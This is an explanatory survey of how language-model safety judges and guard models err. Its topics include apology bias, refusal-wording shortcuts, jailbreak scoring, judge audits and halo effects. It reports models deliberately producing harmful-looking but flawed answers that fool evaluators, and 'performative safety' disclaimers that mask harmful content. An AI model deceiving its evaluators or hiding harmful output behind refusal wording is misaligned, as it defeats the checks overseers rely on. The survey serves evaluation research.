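Repeating the comparisons did not reveal the bias toward apologies. Mixtral 8x7B gave identical verdicts on a rerun, yet it had a score of 40 in favour of apologies. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7 percent of its verdicts, but the changes mostly cancelled out and moved its win rates by only 0.5 points.

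A judge's agreement with human labels did not show how much apologies affected it either. Command R Plus was almost unaffected by apologies but tied for the lowest agreement, while Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement and a strong preference for apologies. Across the eleven judges, agreement correlated with the size of the apology effect at about 0.5 in the first test and about 0.1 in the second. Neither figure is reliable with so few judges, but there is no sign that the judges that agreed most with people were more resistant to apologies.

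Some of the disagreement between the human annotators and the judges may come from their instructions. When two responses were equally safe, the annotators were encouraged to choose the better-quality one, while the judges were told to call a tie.

Larger models generally agreed more with people, but they were not consistently less affected by apologies. Llama 3 70B preferred the copy with the apology more often than Llama 3 8B did, while Claude 3 Sonnet preferred it less often than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. In the second test, the smaller model was more affected in four of the five families, with GPT-4 as the exception. Larger models may not be reliably less affected because apologies do accompany safe responses in training data, and a more capable model can learn that association just as well. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not test this explanation.

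Language-model judges also seem to favour refusals when they rate responses more generally. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that they rated refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than human users did, but found no such difference for refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of current data. This suggests that the judges reward the appeal to safety and not just the failure to answer. However, users may dislike ethical refusals because they are unhelpful, so the difference does not show that the judges misjudged harm.

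### What juries fixed

A common remedy for a biased judge is a jury, in which several models decide by majority vote. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried one jury of the larger models, one of the smaller models, and one of three models chosen for their agreement with people, their robustness or their opposing biases. This third jury consisted of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B.

The selected jury was the most robust of the three juries and much less sensitive than most individual judges, but it still reacted to apologies and to the order of the responses. All three agreed with people in 70 or 71 percent of cases, about as often as the best single judge.

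A jury can cancel only biases that its members do not share. In the second test, Llama 3 70B favoured the first response by 18 points and Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second by 16, so their errors partly offset each other. Both preferred apologies, and two such jurors can outvote a neutral third. Command R was the only judge with a clear bias against apologies, and adding it would have offset one error with another. The researchers also chose the jurors using results from the same experiments, so the jury might perform worse on new material.

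### How a guard model could learn the proxy

Guard models learn from labelled examples, so their training data can show whether they could have learned to treat refusal as a sign of safety. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two data sets used to train guard models. WildGuardMix is the source of training data for WildGuard, and GR-Train is the training set for GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The counts below cover responses to harmful requests.

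| Response and label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A rule that labelled every refusal harmless and every other response harmful would match 89 percent of these labels in WildGuardMix and 93 percent in GR-Train, much like the refusal rule in the earlier example of 1,000 responses.

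A guard can learn the shortcut and still do better than this rule, because the harmless compliant responses force it to make some use of content when there is no refusal. But suppose one guard labels a response harmful whenever the content is harmful, and another does the same unless the response contains refusal wording. They give different labels only to harmful responses that contain such wording. If the training data has no examples of these, both guards can fit it equally well, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

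GR-Train contains 114 harmful refusals, only 0.26 percent of its responses to harmful requests. A guard that got every one of them wrong would lose about a quarter of a percentage point of accuracy, so training does little to teach it that a refusal can be harmful.

The empty category in WildGuardMix results partly from how its developers defined and applied the labels. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes instructing language models to refuse or comply with each request, then using GPT-4 to label the responses. The labeling prompt asked GPT-4 to judge whether a response was harmful only if it did not refuse. A response that refused and then complied counted as compliance, so some responses labeled "compliance, harmful" could contain refusal wording.

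The counts in the table concern the label "refusal", so they don't measure how often refusal wording appears in harmful responses. Measuring that would require searching the text of the 8,341 harmful responses. Rao and colleagues added some examples of compliance with caveats and warnings, but most of these answered harmless requests, so they would give a guard few examples of harmful responses with cautious wording.

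*Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a data set from NVIDIA, widens the range of safe responses by adding 5,200 in which a model avoided engaging with a harmful request. Some refuse directly, while others explain the possible consequences, offer a different kind of help or steer the conversation to a safer topic. Many of these responses lack a standard apology, so a guard trained on them can rely less on refusal wording to predict the harmless label.

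The extra responses might weaken the shortcut, but Ghosh and colleagues also label refusals safe as a rule, so these responses only add variety among safe answers. None of them pairs refusal wording with harmful content, so a guard could still learn that such wording guarantees safety.

Feng and colleagues tested nine guard models and found that refusal wording could make them label harmful responses as harmless. This happened most often in guards trained on the two audited data sets and much less often in guards trained on Aegis2.0 or data derived from it. The pattern fits the training-data explanation but does not prove it, because the guards also differ in their underlying models and training methods. A stronger test would be to train the same model on each kind of data and compare the results.

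### Suppressing the shortcut

Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut without retraining the guards. They searched each guard for attention heads and neurons, two kinds of internal component, that contributed to the changed verdicts but were not needed for its normal behaviour. They then permanently switched off these components, which made up between 0.7 and 8.6 percent of those they considered, depending on the guard.

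A guard can catch a harmful response but pass the same response when refusal wording is present. On WildGuard's test set, the share of all harmful responses missed this way fell from an average of 16.39 percent to 3.44 percent across seven guards. Their average F1 on unaltered responses hardly changed, from 75.3 to 75.0.

However, average recall rose from 71.6 to 76.7 percent, which implies that precision fell from roughly 79 to 73 percent. The altered guards were therefore somewhat more likely to flag responses in general, which could explain part of the improvement. This is unlikely to explain most of WildGuard's improvement, because its failure rate fell by more than 90 percent while its recall rose by less than 5 points and its F1 rose slightly.

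The intervention also provides evidence that a guard can recognise refusals without relying on the shortcut. Five of the guards separately classify whether a response is a refusal, and their F1 on this task changed by at most 2.11 points after the intervention. If the shortcut and refusal recognition had depended entirely on the same components, removing the shortcut should have badly damaged refusal recognition.

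The guards' original verdicts also show that a guard did not always mistake the response for a refusal before calling it harmless. When refusal wording changed a guard's verdict on harm, its verdict on refusal changed too in only 19 to 66 percent of cases, depending on the guard.

The separation is only partial. Removing only neurons eliminated the measured failures in WildGuard but lowered its F1 for harm from 76 to 42. Feng and colleagues got a good result only by removing both neurons and attention heads.

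### Separate internal directions for harm and refusal

Research on chat models gives another reason to think a judge could distinguish harm from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the internal states of three models as they processed requests. Each state is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a high-dimensional space.

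The model's internal states at the end of a user's request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those after the formatting markers that follow the request grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. The researchers found a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, and found a refusal direction the same way. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

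Pushing a model's internal state along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make it refuse a harmless request. To separate the two effects, Zhao and colleagues added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The correct answer was "No", which is also the kind of negative reply that a push toward refusal should encourage. Pushing along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Yes", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This difference is better evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately than low similarity between the directions alone.

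The harmfulness direction might partly represent alarming words rather than harm, because the harmful and ordinary requests used to find it probably differ in vocabulary. But a classifier based on the direction correctly classified 79 to 100 percent of the harmless XSTest requests that the models had wrongly refused, and those requests contain alarming words by design. Llama Guard 3 correctly classified 50 to 84 percent of the same requests.

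These results concern requests to chat models, so they do not show that guard models represent the harmfulness of responses in the same way. Even a guard model that does could still base its verdict on refusal wording. But the results make it less likely that mistaking refusal wording for safety is an unavoidable limit of language models.

### When refusal wording is good evidence

Refusal wording is still informative about harm in ordinary use. In GR-Train, only 0.6 percent of refusals were harmful, compared with 88 percent of compliant responses to harmful requests. The wording is especially useful when the rest of a response is ambiguous or cut short.

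Compliance is a less reliable sign of harm than refusal is of safety. In WildGuardMix, 22 percent of the compliant responses to harmful requests were harmless, so tests that treat every response without a refusal as a successful attack can count harmless responses as successes.

The value of refusal wording as evidence of safety depends on how often it appears in harmful and harmless responses. Suppose that 10 percent of responses are harmful, and that refusal wording appears in 60 percent of harmless responses and 1 percent of harmful ones. A response with the wording then has only about a 0.2 percent chance of being harmful. If the wording later appeared in half of the harmful responses, the chance would rise to about 8 percent, close to the original 10 percent. The wording would then be almost useless for predicting harm, but a judge trained on the earlier responses would still treat it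 as a sign of safety.

This change could happen without anyone trying to deceive the judge. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, has a category called performative safety, in which a model adds disclaimers or ethical caveats but still provides the harmful information. If a model did this often, cautious wording would be a weaker sign of safety. Training a model against a judge that rewards such wording could have the same effect, because adding an apology is easier than withholding the harmful content.

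Refusal wording also stops being useful evidence once a judge has read and understood the whole response, because the judge can check directly whether the response withholds the dangerous information. An apology does not make that information less dangerous if the response includes it.

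## Scoring jailbreak tests: compliance, empty answers and a human audit

A jailbreak is an attempt to make an AI model answer a harmful request that its safety training would normally make it refuse. Researchers test jailbreaks by sending many such requests to a model, called the victim model, and using a judge to decide which responses count as successes. In many early studies, the judge was a list of refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and any response that contained none of them counted as a success.

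Matching refusal phrases takes almost no compute and always gives the same result, but at best it measures whether the model complied, so it can count a useless answer as a successful jailbreak. An earlier paper had reported a 43 percent success rate on GPT-4 from translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, and it printed the opening of an answer that looked dangerous. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attack, examined the full answers and found that most were vacuous or incoherent.

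### A rubric for useful answers

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT, which consists of 313 forbidden requests and an evaluator. The evaluator is a language model that reads the request and the response, reasons in writing about how well the response answers the request, and gives three scores. One records whether the model refused (1) or not (0). The other two rate how specific and how convincing the response is, from 1 to 5, and are then rescaled so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. The final score is:

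score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

If a response does not refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, those ratings are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.5, and its final score is their average, 0.625. A rambling response that gets 1 on both scales scores 0, the same as a refusal. Because a refusal scores 0 regardless of the other ratings, an evaluator that misclassified an apology as a refusal would give 0 to a response that then supplied everything the user asked for.

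To compare evaluators with people, the team paid five labellers to rate how fully the jailbreak had succeeded in each of 1,361 responses, and took the median rating. The responses came from 17 attacks on four victim models. One of the models was Dolphin, whose developers had removed its safety training. Including it ensured that the set contained some genuinely harmful answers.

Scores run from 0 to 1. In the table, bias is the evaluator's average score minus the human average, and average error is the mean absolute difference from the human score. The last column compares the evaluator's ranking of the attacks with the human ranking for one victim model.

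| Evaluator | Bias | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-phrase matching | 0.48 | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked whether the response refuses | 0.35 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 Judge (rates harmfulness) | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| PAIR (rates violations of ethical, legal or safety guidelines) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | −0.16 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
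| StrongREJECT, small fine-tuned version | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric version | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.85 |

Refusal-phrase matching overstated success by almost half the scale. Replacing the phrase list with a language model that looked for refusals helped only a little, so the main problem was the choice to measure refusal. The moderation filter understated success because it missed most of the harmful answers. The classifier released with HarmBench did nearly as well as StrongREJECT.

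The average errors make evaluators that give low scores look more accurate than they are. The reported averages imply that people rated about three quarters of the responses completely harmless, so an evaluator that gave every response 0 would have had an average error of about 0.2, similar to PAIR's. The rank correlations don't have this weakness, because an evaluator that gives every response the same score can't rank the attacks. With only 17 attacks, the negative correlations for the refusal-based evaluators could be due to chance, but they provide no evidence that these evaluators can identify the most effective attacks.

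Souly and colleagues suspected that the attacks themselves were making the answers worse. To test this, they applied 37 attacks to harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin. Dolphin readily answers such requests, so any drop in its scores should reflect a loss of ability. They also applied the attacks to harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the attacks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower the quality of the answers. Exceptions included attacks that use another language model to rephrase the request or argue for it. Scoring attacks by whether the model refuses therefore favours many of those that degrade the answers most.

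### Detailed answers that are wrong

StrongREJECT's rubric rates whether an answer is specific and convincing, and a false answer can be both. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"*, argue that many apparent jailbreaks are hallucinations, in which the model's answer is false, irrelevant or incoherent.

The BabyBLUE evaluator adds several checks to the HarmBench classifier. If the classifier flags a response, a language model without safety restrictions assesses whether the classifier was right. If the response is still flagged, BabyBLUE checks its coherence and relevance. The last checks depend on the type of request. BabyBLUE runs computer code in an isolated environment, compares technical claims with experts' reference answers, and scores harassing text for toxicity.

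Human experts reviewed 200 responses and judged 90 harmful. The table compares BabyBLUE with the HarmBench classifier and with the refusal-phrase method from AdvBench, an earlier collection of harmful requests. As before, d′ measures how well a judge separates harmful from harmless items.

| Evaluator | Harmful responses flagged (of 90) | Harmless responses flagged (of 110) | Precision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
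| Refusal phrases | 40 | 55 | 42% | −0.1 |
| HarmBench classifier | 70 | 40 | 64% | 1.1 |
| BabyBLUE | 68 | 11 | 86% | 2.0 |

Searching for refusal phrases was no better than guessing, since it flagged half of the harmless responses and slightly less than half of the harmful ones. BabyBLUE's extra checks apply only to responses the classifier has flagged, so the difference between the last two rows shows their effect. They removed 29 of the classifier's 40 false positives and lost only 2 of its 70 correct detections.

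Half of the 200 responses came from a data set that Mei and colleagues built to suit these checks, so BabyBLUE may perform worse on other data. Its fact-checking works best when an expert has written a reference answer. Without one, the language model relies on its own knowledge, which may be no better than the victim model's.

The choice of evaluator can greatly change a published result. One automated attack on Meta's Llama 2 7B had a success rate of 51 percent when responses were checked for refusal phrases, 28 percent with the HarmBench classifier and 9 percent with BabyBLUE.

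These three figures partly measure different things. If a model tries to help with a crime but gets the facts wrong, its safety training has still failed, and a more capable model with the same training might get them right. Compliance is therefore a reasonable construct for testing safety training, but estimating how much an attacker would gain requires a measure that includes accuracy. False content can also do harm, since wrong instructions for handling dangerous materials could injure the person who follows them.

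### Harmful-sounding answers that models fake

A model can also give a wrong answer on purpose. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) instructed more than 80 models to answer clearly harmful requests with text that looked harmful but was deliberately flawed. They discarded refusals and gave the remaining answers to eight judges, including StrongREJECT, the HarmBench classifier and several guard models.

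The fakes fooled all eight to some degree, and more capable models produced more convincing ones. StrongREJECT did poorly even with GPT-5-mini as its language model. The original Llama Guard gave the fakes the lowest scores, but Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to its known tendency to flag very little, which also makes it miss a great deal of real harm.

This result depends on the fakes being harmless, and the main evidence for that comes from the models' internal states. The researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read those states, to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. They validated the probes on arithmetic problems reworded to involve harmful topics, whose answers anyone can check. The probes worked well on some larger models, with an F1 of 96 percent for QwQ-32B, and badly on small ones, with an F1 of 8 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters.

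In three models with 32 billion parameters, the probes flagged more than 99 percent of the faked answers and less than 5 percent of answers to ordinary requests. The two sets of requests also differ in topic, so the probes might have been detecting harmful subject matter. Another experiment makes that less likely. The researchers attacked a model that had ordinary safety instructions until it complied with harmful requests, and the probe classified those answers as honest. When the instructions told the model to fake its answers, the probe classified 96 percent of the apparently harmful ones as dishonest. However, a dishonest answer can still contain some correct and dangerous details, which the probe would not reveal.

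It is unclear how many published jailbreak successes are fakes of this kind. In a separate experiment, the researchers told models they could refuse, comply or fake an answer, and gave an example of each. Many models often chose to fake, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never did. These rates do not show how often models fake answers when the prompt doesn't offer that option.

### Four judges and 6,642 human labels

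The studies above each examined one way that a judge can mistake a failed jailbreak for a successful one. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a preprint from March 2026, examines how often judges are right across the range of responses that jailbreak tests produce. Some of the same researchers had already argued in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) that every stage of safety testing adds noise, including the judging. They also blamed small data sets and inconsistent methods.

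The new study tested four judges on 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some attacks sent the harmful request unchanged, while others searched automatically for wording that worked or drew many responses to the same request. The main test used 2,746 of the responses, with equal numbers labelled harmful and harmless for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time.

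Many of the judges' results were close to chance. When the researchers sent undisguised harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was 45 percent on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent on responses from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the cutoff would not have made JailJudge, another of the judges, accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's responses, because its AUROC there ranged from only 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Averaging several judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

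The researchers also examined whether agreement among judges is a sign that they are right. If p is the share of judges that call a response harmful, their concordance score is:

concordance = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, the concordance score is 1 when they all agree, about 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. The researchers averaged the scores for each of 100 harmful behaviours, the tasks that the requests ask for help with. For several behaviours, average concordance was close to 1 even though most verdicts contradicted the human labels.

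The researchers released two data sets based on these results. JudgeStressTest contains 971 responses that at most one judge classified correctly. To check that the difficulty was not specific to particular judges, they held out one judge at a time and looked at the responses that all the others got wrong. Judges that were right 51 to 59 percent of the time overall were right on only 17 to 30 percent of these. If the judges' errors were independent, the held-out judge would have been about as accurate on these responses as it was overall. So the judges share errors, or some of the human labels are wrong. Selecting responses that nearly every judge appears to get wrong also tends to pick out mislabelled ones.

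The other data set, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 behaviours on which the judges were most accurate. This raises average accuracy from 57 to 70 percent, although a figure caption gives the starting point as 53. The researchers appear to have chosen the behaviours and measured the improvement on the same data, so some of the gain is probably luck. Judges may also do better on these behaviours because the harm is more obvious. If so, the benchmark would be easier to score, but we would learn less from it about subtle harm.

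### How repeated sampling inflates success

A judge that rarely makes mistakes can still produce a badly inflated attack success rate. Many evaluations draw several responses to each request and count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless responses, the probability that it flags at least one of n independent harmless responses is:

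1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

| False-positive rate | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

Suppose an attack collects 100 responses to each of 100 requests. It gets a harmful answer to 10 of the requests, and the judge catches all 10. The other 90 requests yield only harmless responses, but if the judge has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, it will flag at least one response for about 57 of them. The reported success rate is then about 67 percent, while the true rate is 10 percent.

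The inflation is smaller if the judge's errors cluster on particular requests. In the extreme case, the judge would always flag harmless responses to 1 percent of the requests and never flag harmless responses to the rest, so repeated sampling would add no inflation. Real judges' errors are presumably only partly clustered.

An attack that searches for responses with high judge scores could do worse than random sampling, because it may find responses that the judge scores wrongly. In the audit, researchers followed several attacks as they optimised their prompts, and human ratings of the responses' harmfulness stayed roughly level. This is consistent with the idea that optimisation mostly overcomes refusal and does not make the answers more harmful. But people rated only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, even from the early stages of an attack. The researchers acknowledge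 that this probably raised the starting ratings, which would make any later increase harder to see.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

To allow for false positives, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each attack's success rate by the judge's precision:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

Suppose attack A draws many responses per request and the judge reports success on 80 percent of requests, but only 40 percent of those successes are real. Attack B makes one attempt per request, and the judge reports success on 50 percent of requests, of which 90 percent are real. The corrected rates are 0.80 × 0.40 = 32 percent for A and 0.50 × 0.90 = 45 percent for B, so B is the stronger attack despite its lower reported rate. Something similar happened in the audit with the smallest Gemma model, where best-of-N, an attack that draws many variations until one succeeds, had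 the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one.

The correction removes false successes but does not restore the real ones that the judge missed. To estimate the true rate, one must also divide by recall, the share of real successes that the judge detects:

true success rate = reported success rate × precision / recall

If the judge detects only half of A's real successes but 90 percent of B's, the true rates are 0.32 / 0.50 = 64 percent for A and 0.45 / 0.90 = 50 percent for B, so A is the stronger attack despite its lower measured rate. Recall could plausibly differ between attacks because attacks often change the style of the response. In *Know Thy Judge*, small changes that left the content equally harmful raised a judge's false-negative rate by as much as 0.24. A judge's recall could therefore drop from 90 percent to 66 percent.

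Precision also has to be measured on responses like those in the test. A judge that detects 90 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones has a precision of 95 percent when half the responses are harmful. When only 1 percent are harmful, its precision is 15 percent. A precision figure from the judge's original validation can therefore be badly wrong for a new attack or a better-defended model.

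Testers can also require more than one flagged response per request, as the audit recommends. If each flagged response has a 40 percent chance of being a real success and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of five is real is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. Five flagged responses are therefore stronger evidence than one that the model can fail on that request, but the gain is smaller if the judge repeats the same mistake.

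### How far the coin-flip result reaches

In the audit, people labelled only responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. This excluded most refusals and other obviously harmless answers, which judges usually get right, so the audit's title is too strong in suggesting that judges are right about half the time in jailbreak tests.

Filtering with one judge can also make other good judges look no better than chance. Suppose 300 of 1,000 responses are harmful, and the filtering judge flags 95 percent of the harmful responses and 5 percent of the harmless ones. The filtered set then contains 285 harmful and 35 harmless responses. A second judge that always gives the same verdicts is 95 percent accurate on the full set, but it calls everything in the filtered set harmful. If researchers then balance the filtered set by taking 35 responses of each kind, the second judge's accuracy is 50 percent.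 The real judges differed from StrongREJECT, but the more closely they agreed with it, the more the filter would have lowered their accuracy.

The result is still meaningful despite the filter. The balanced set needed 1,373 harmless responses, all of which came from the 6,642 that StrongREJECT had flagged, so at least about 21 percent of its flags were wrong according to the human labels. The exact share is uncertain because the preprint's counts of harmful and harmless labels do not match its percentages. The paper's listing at ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, repeats the total but gives no breakdown.

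A set with few refusals is also a good test of discriminant validity, because a judge cannot do well on it by detecting compliance alone. The audit therefore suggests that judges struggle to tell harmful compliance from harmless compliance. It is weaker evidence that half of all their verdicts are wrong.

Even that conclusion depends on what the human labels measured. The labellers rated whether a response complied with the request and served its harmful intent, not whether its content would work. They could therefore label an enthusiastic but nonsensical answer harmful when a judge designed to detect useful information would score it harmless. This difference in definition may explain some of the apparent errors, including those where nearly all the judges contradicted the labels. Experts could find out how many by rereading those responses.

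A later comparison of judges found much more favourable results. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled responses. Five work by prompting a general-purpose language model, so Mu used the same model for all five, a recent Qwen model without safety restrictions. The sixth, the HarmBench classifier, is a language model fine-tuned for the task.

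The first set has 400 responses and includes refusals. JADES was the most accurate evaluator. It breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each. It matched the human labels in 92.3 percent of cases and wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of the failed attacks. StrongREJECT matched them in 89.5 percent and the HarmBench classifier in 88.3 percent.

The second set is closer to the audit because none of its 330 responses are refusals. People labelled only 73 of them successful, so always answering "failed" would be right 78 percent of the time. Averaging each evaluator's accuracy on successful and failed attacks removes this advantage and gives the accuracy expected on a balanced set, where guessing would score 50 percent. Mu's figures give averages of about 94 percent for JADES, 92 percent for StrongREJECT and 82 percent for the single-question prompt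 from JailbreakBench, one of the two weakest evaluators in the comparison. All three therefore do much better than guessing even when the set contains no refusals.

Better language models cannot fully explain the contrast with the audit either. The HarmBench classifier scored 88.3 percent on Mu's first set and between 45 and 58 percent on undisguised requests in the audit. If both studies used the standard version, the difference must come from the responses or the labels. The responses in Mu's second set all came from GPT-4o mini, which probably writes clearer answers than the small models in the audit. People also labelled the responses in that set before any judge had filtered them for apparent success.

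Mu's results may also be too favourable. The team that proposed JADES built the first set, and the team behind another of the six evaluators built the second, so the labels may follow a definition of success that suits evaluators of this type. JADES did best on both sets, so its lead probably doesn't come only from its own team's data. Mu worked alone, and both sets are small and in English. Dev and colleagues found no judge that was reliable across all four benchmarks they used, so high accuracy on two sets may not carry over to a third.

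*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared the joint verdict of three automated evaluators with human labels on 600 responses from four newer victim models, including Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The verdict matched the labels in 89.0 percent of cases. The false-positive rate was 4.6 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3 percent for every other model.

In the second of two validation rounds, people who did not know the earlier verdicts relabelled every response on which the evaluators and the original label disagreed. This is a sensible way to find labelling mistakes, but it misses any that the evaluators shared, because nobody rechecked the responses on which they agreed with the label. It can also only raise measured agreement or leave it unchanged.

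The evaluators' main error was missing real jailbreaks: 11.4 percent of them in cybersecurity, their best area, and 33 percent in biology. If they reported a 20 percent success rate for biology and every reported success was real, the true rate would be about 30 percent. Multiplying the reported rate by precision would leave it at 20 percent, and if there were any false positives, would lower it further below the true rate.

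## Judges asked to rate several criteria separately

An attack success rate reduces each response to one verdict, but a response can be harmful in several ways. Some evaluators therefore ask a judge for separate ratings, for example of harmful content, bad advice and discrimination. The judge might assess each criterion separately, or it might base all three ratings on one general impression, in which case the scores would look more informative than they are.

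### The halo effect

The halo effect is a rater's tendency to let a general impression affect ratings of separate qualities. In an early study, for example, ratings of teachers' intelligence rose with ratings of their voices. A safety judge with this tendency might give a rude reply worse ratings on both the medical advice and discrimination criteria, even if the rudeness was relevant to neither.

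A general impression that affects all of a judge's ratings raises the correlations between them. Suppose bad advice and discrimination truly correlate at 0.30 across a set of responses. Suppose also that 50 percent of the variance in each rating comes from the criterion being rated, 40 percent from the general impression, which is unrelated to either criterion, and 10 percent from random error. The ratings then correlate at 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.4 = 0.55.

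A judge with no halo could also produce a correlation of 0.55. If 90 percent of the variance in each set of ratings came from its criterion and 10 percent from random error, and the true correlation between the criteria was 0.61, the ratings would correlate at 0.9 × 0.61 = 0.55. A high correlation is a reason to suspect a halo, but confirming one requires an independent estimate of how closely the criteria are related.

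### Five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. The benchmark measures general quality, not safety, but safety was one of the five criteria in their rubric, along with correctness, completeness, conciseness and style. Four language models acted as judges. For each question, a judge compared one model's answer with a baseline model's on every criterion, then gave an overall verdict in the same reply. The researchers instructed the judges not to mix criteria.

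Schematic adherence is their measure of how well the criterion ratings explain the overall verdict. They fitted this equation to each judge's ratings:

overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + β₃ × safety + β₄ × conciseness + β₅ × style + error

They also fitted a version with squared ratings and products of pairs of ratings. R² is the share of variance in the overall verdicts that an equation explains, and schematic adherence is the higher R² of the two versions. The table gives the share left unexplained.

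| Judge | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | not reported |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | not reported |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges do not follow their own rubric. However, the instructions asked the judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for each question, and an equation with fixed weights cannot capture that. Suppose a judge's correctness and style ratings are uncorrelated, and its overall verdict copies the correctness rating on half of the questions and the style rating on the rest. The equation would explain only 50 percent of the variance, even though every verdict followed exactly from a rating. Unreadable replies may also have added noise, because the researchers recorded "no preference" when they could not extract a rating.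 This happened with 8 to 40 percent of DeepSeek-R1-32B's ratings, depending on the set-up.

High adherence would not show that the ratings were distinct, either. A judge that gave the same score to every criterion and to the response overall would have an R² of 100 percent.

To measure discriminant validity, the researchers used two other statistics. The cross-loading ratio comes from factor analysis, which looks for a few latent factors behind many scores. It divides the strength of a criterion's link to its own factor by the strength of its strongest link to another factor. They treat a ratio of 1 as no separation and 2 as strong separation. The other statistic is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, which treats each question as a separate test item:

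HTMT = average correlation between items on different criteria / √(average correlation within the first criterion × average correlation within the second)

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) works much like the correction for measurement error, with within-criterion correlations in place of reliabilities. If items on different criteria correlate at 0.45 on average and items on the same criterion at 0.50, HTMT is 0.90, above the conventional limit of 0.85.

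The researchers combine both statistics with internal consistency into one validity score, and lower it when ratings are missing. Internal consistency counts for half, so a criterion that a judge cannot separate from the others at all can still score 0.5 out of 1. The penalty for missing ratings is also debatable. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave no usable safety rating in 33 percent of cases, but some of its replies marked safety "N/A", which is sensible when a question has nothing to do with safety.

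### What the correlations between criteria show

Most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse and conclude that the judges could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the unexplained variance if both describe single comparisons. When ratings are nearly identical, any weighted average of them is close to each one. In the example where the overall verdict alternates between correctness and style, a correlation of 0.93 between the two would raise the explained share of the variance from 50 to 96.5 percent. The correlations probably compare the models' average scores, while schematic adherence concerns single verdicts.

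Averages can correlate strongly across criteria even when single ratings do not. Suppose differences between models account for 20 percent of the variance in each criterion's ratings, those differences correlate at 0.95 across criteria, and everything else is independent. Single ratings would then correlate at 0.19, but the models' averages over 500 questions would correlate at about 0.94.

The choice of models makes a high correlation between averages even less surprising. One set ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. An accurate judge would rate OPT-125M far below GPT-4 on correctness, completeness and style. The rubric also links correctness to conciseness, since it states that short answers typically score higher on both.

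The researchers also had judges rate correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The scores changed considerably, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so the rankings probably did not result from rating the criteria together. This does not rule out a halo effect, because a judge asked only about style could still be influenced by the answer's general quality. The researchers did not have judges rate safety on its own.

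Arena-Hard Auto normally converts verdicts into Elo-style ratings, which use a method from chess to rank models by their wins and losses. After this conversion, the criteria explained 99.8 percent of the variance in the overall ratings, which the researchers take as evidence that the conversion hides uncertainty. Combining many comparisons cancels random variation anyway. If the researchers fitted the equation to one rating per model, the version with squares and products would have 20 terms for about a dozen models, so it would fit perfectly regardless of the judges' verdicts.

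### Six safety criteria and six judges

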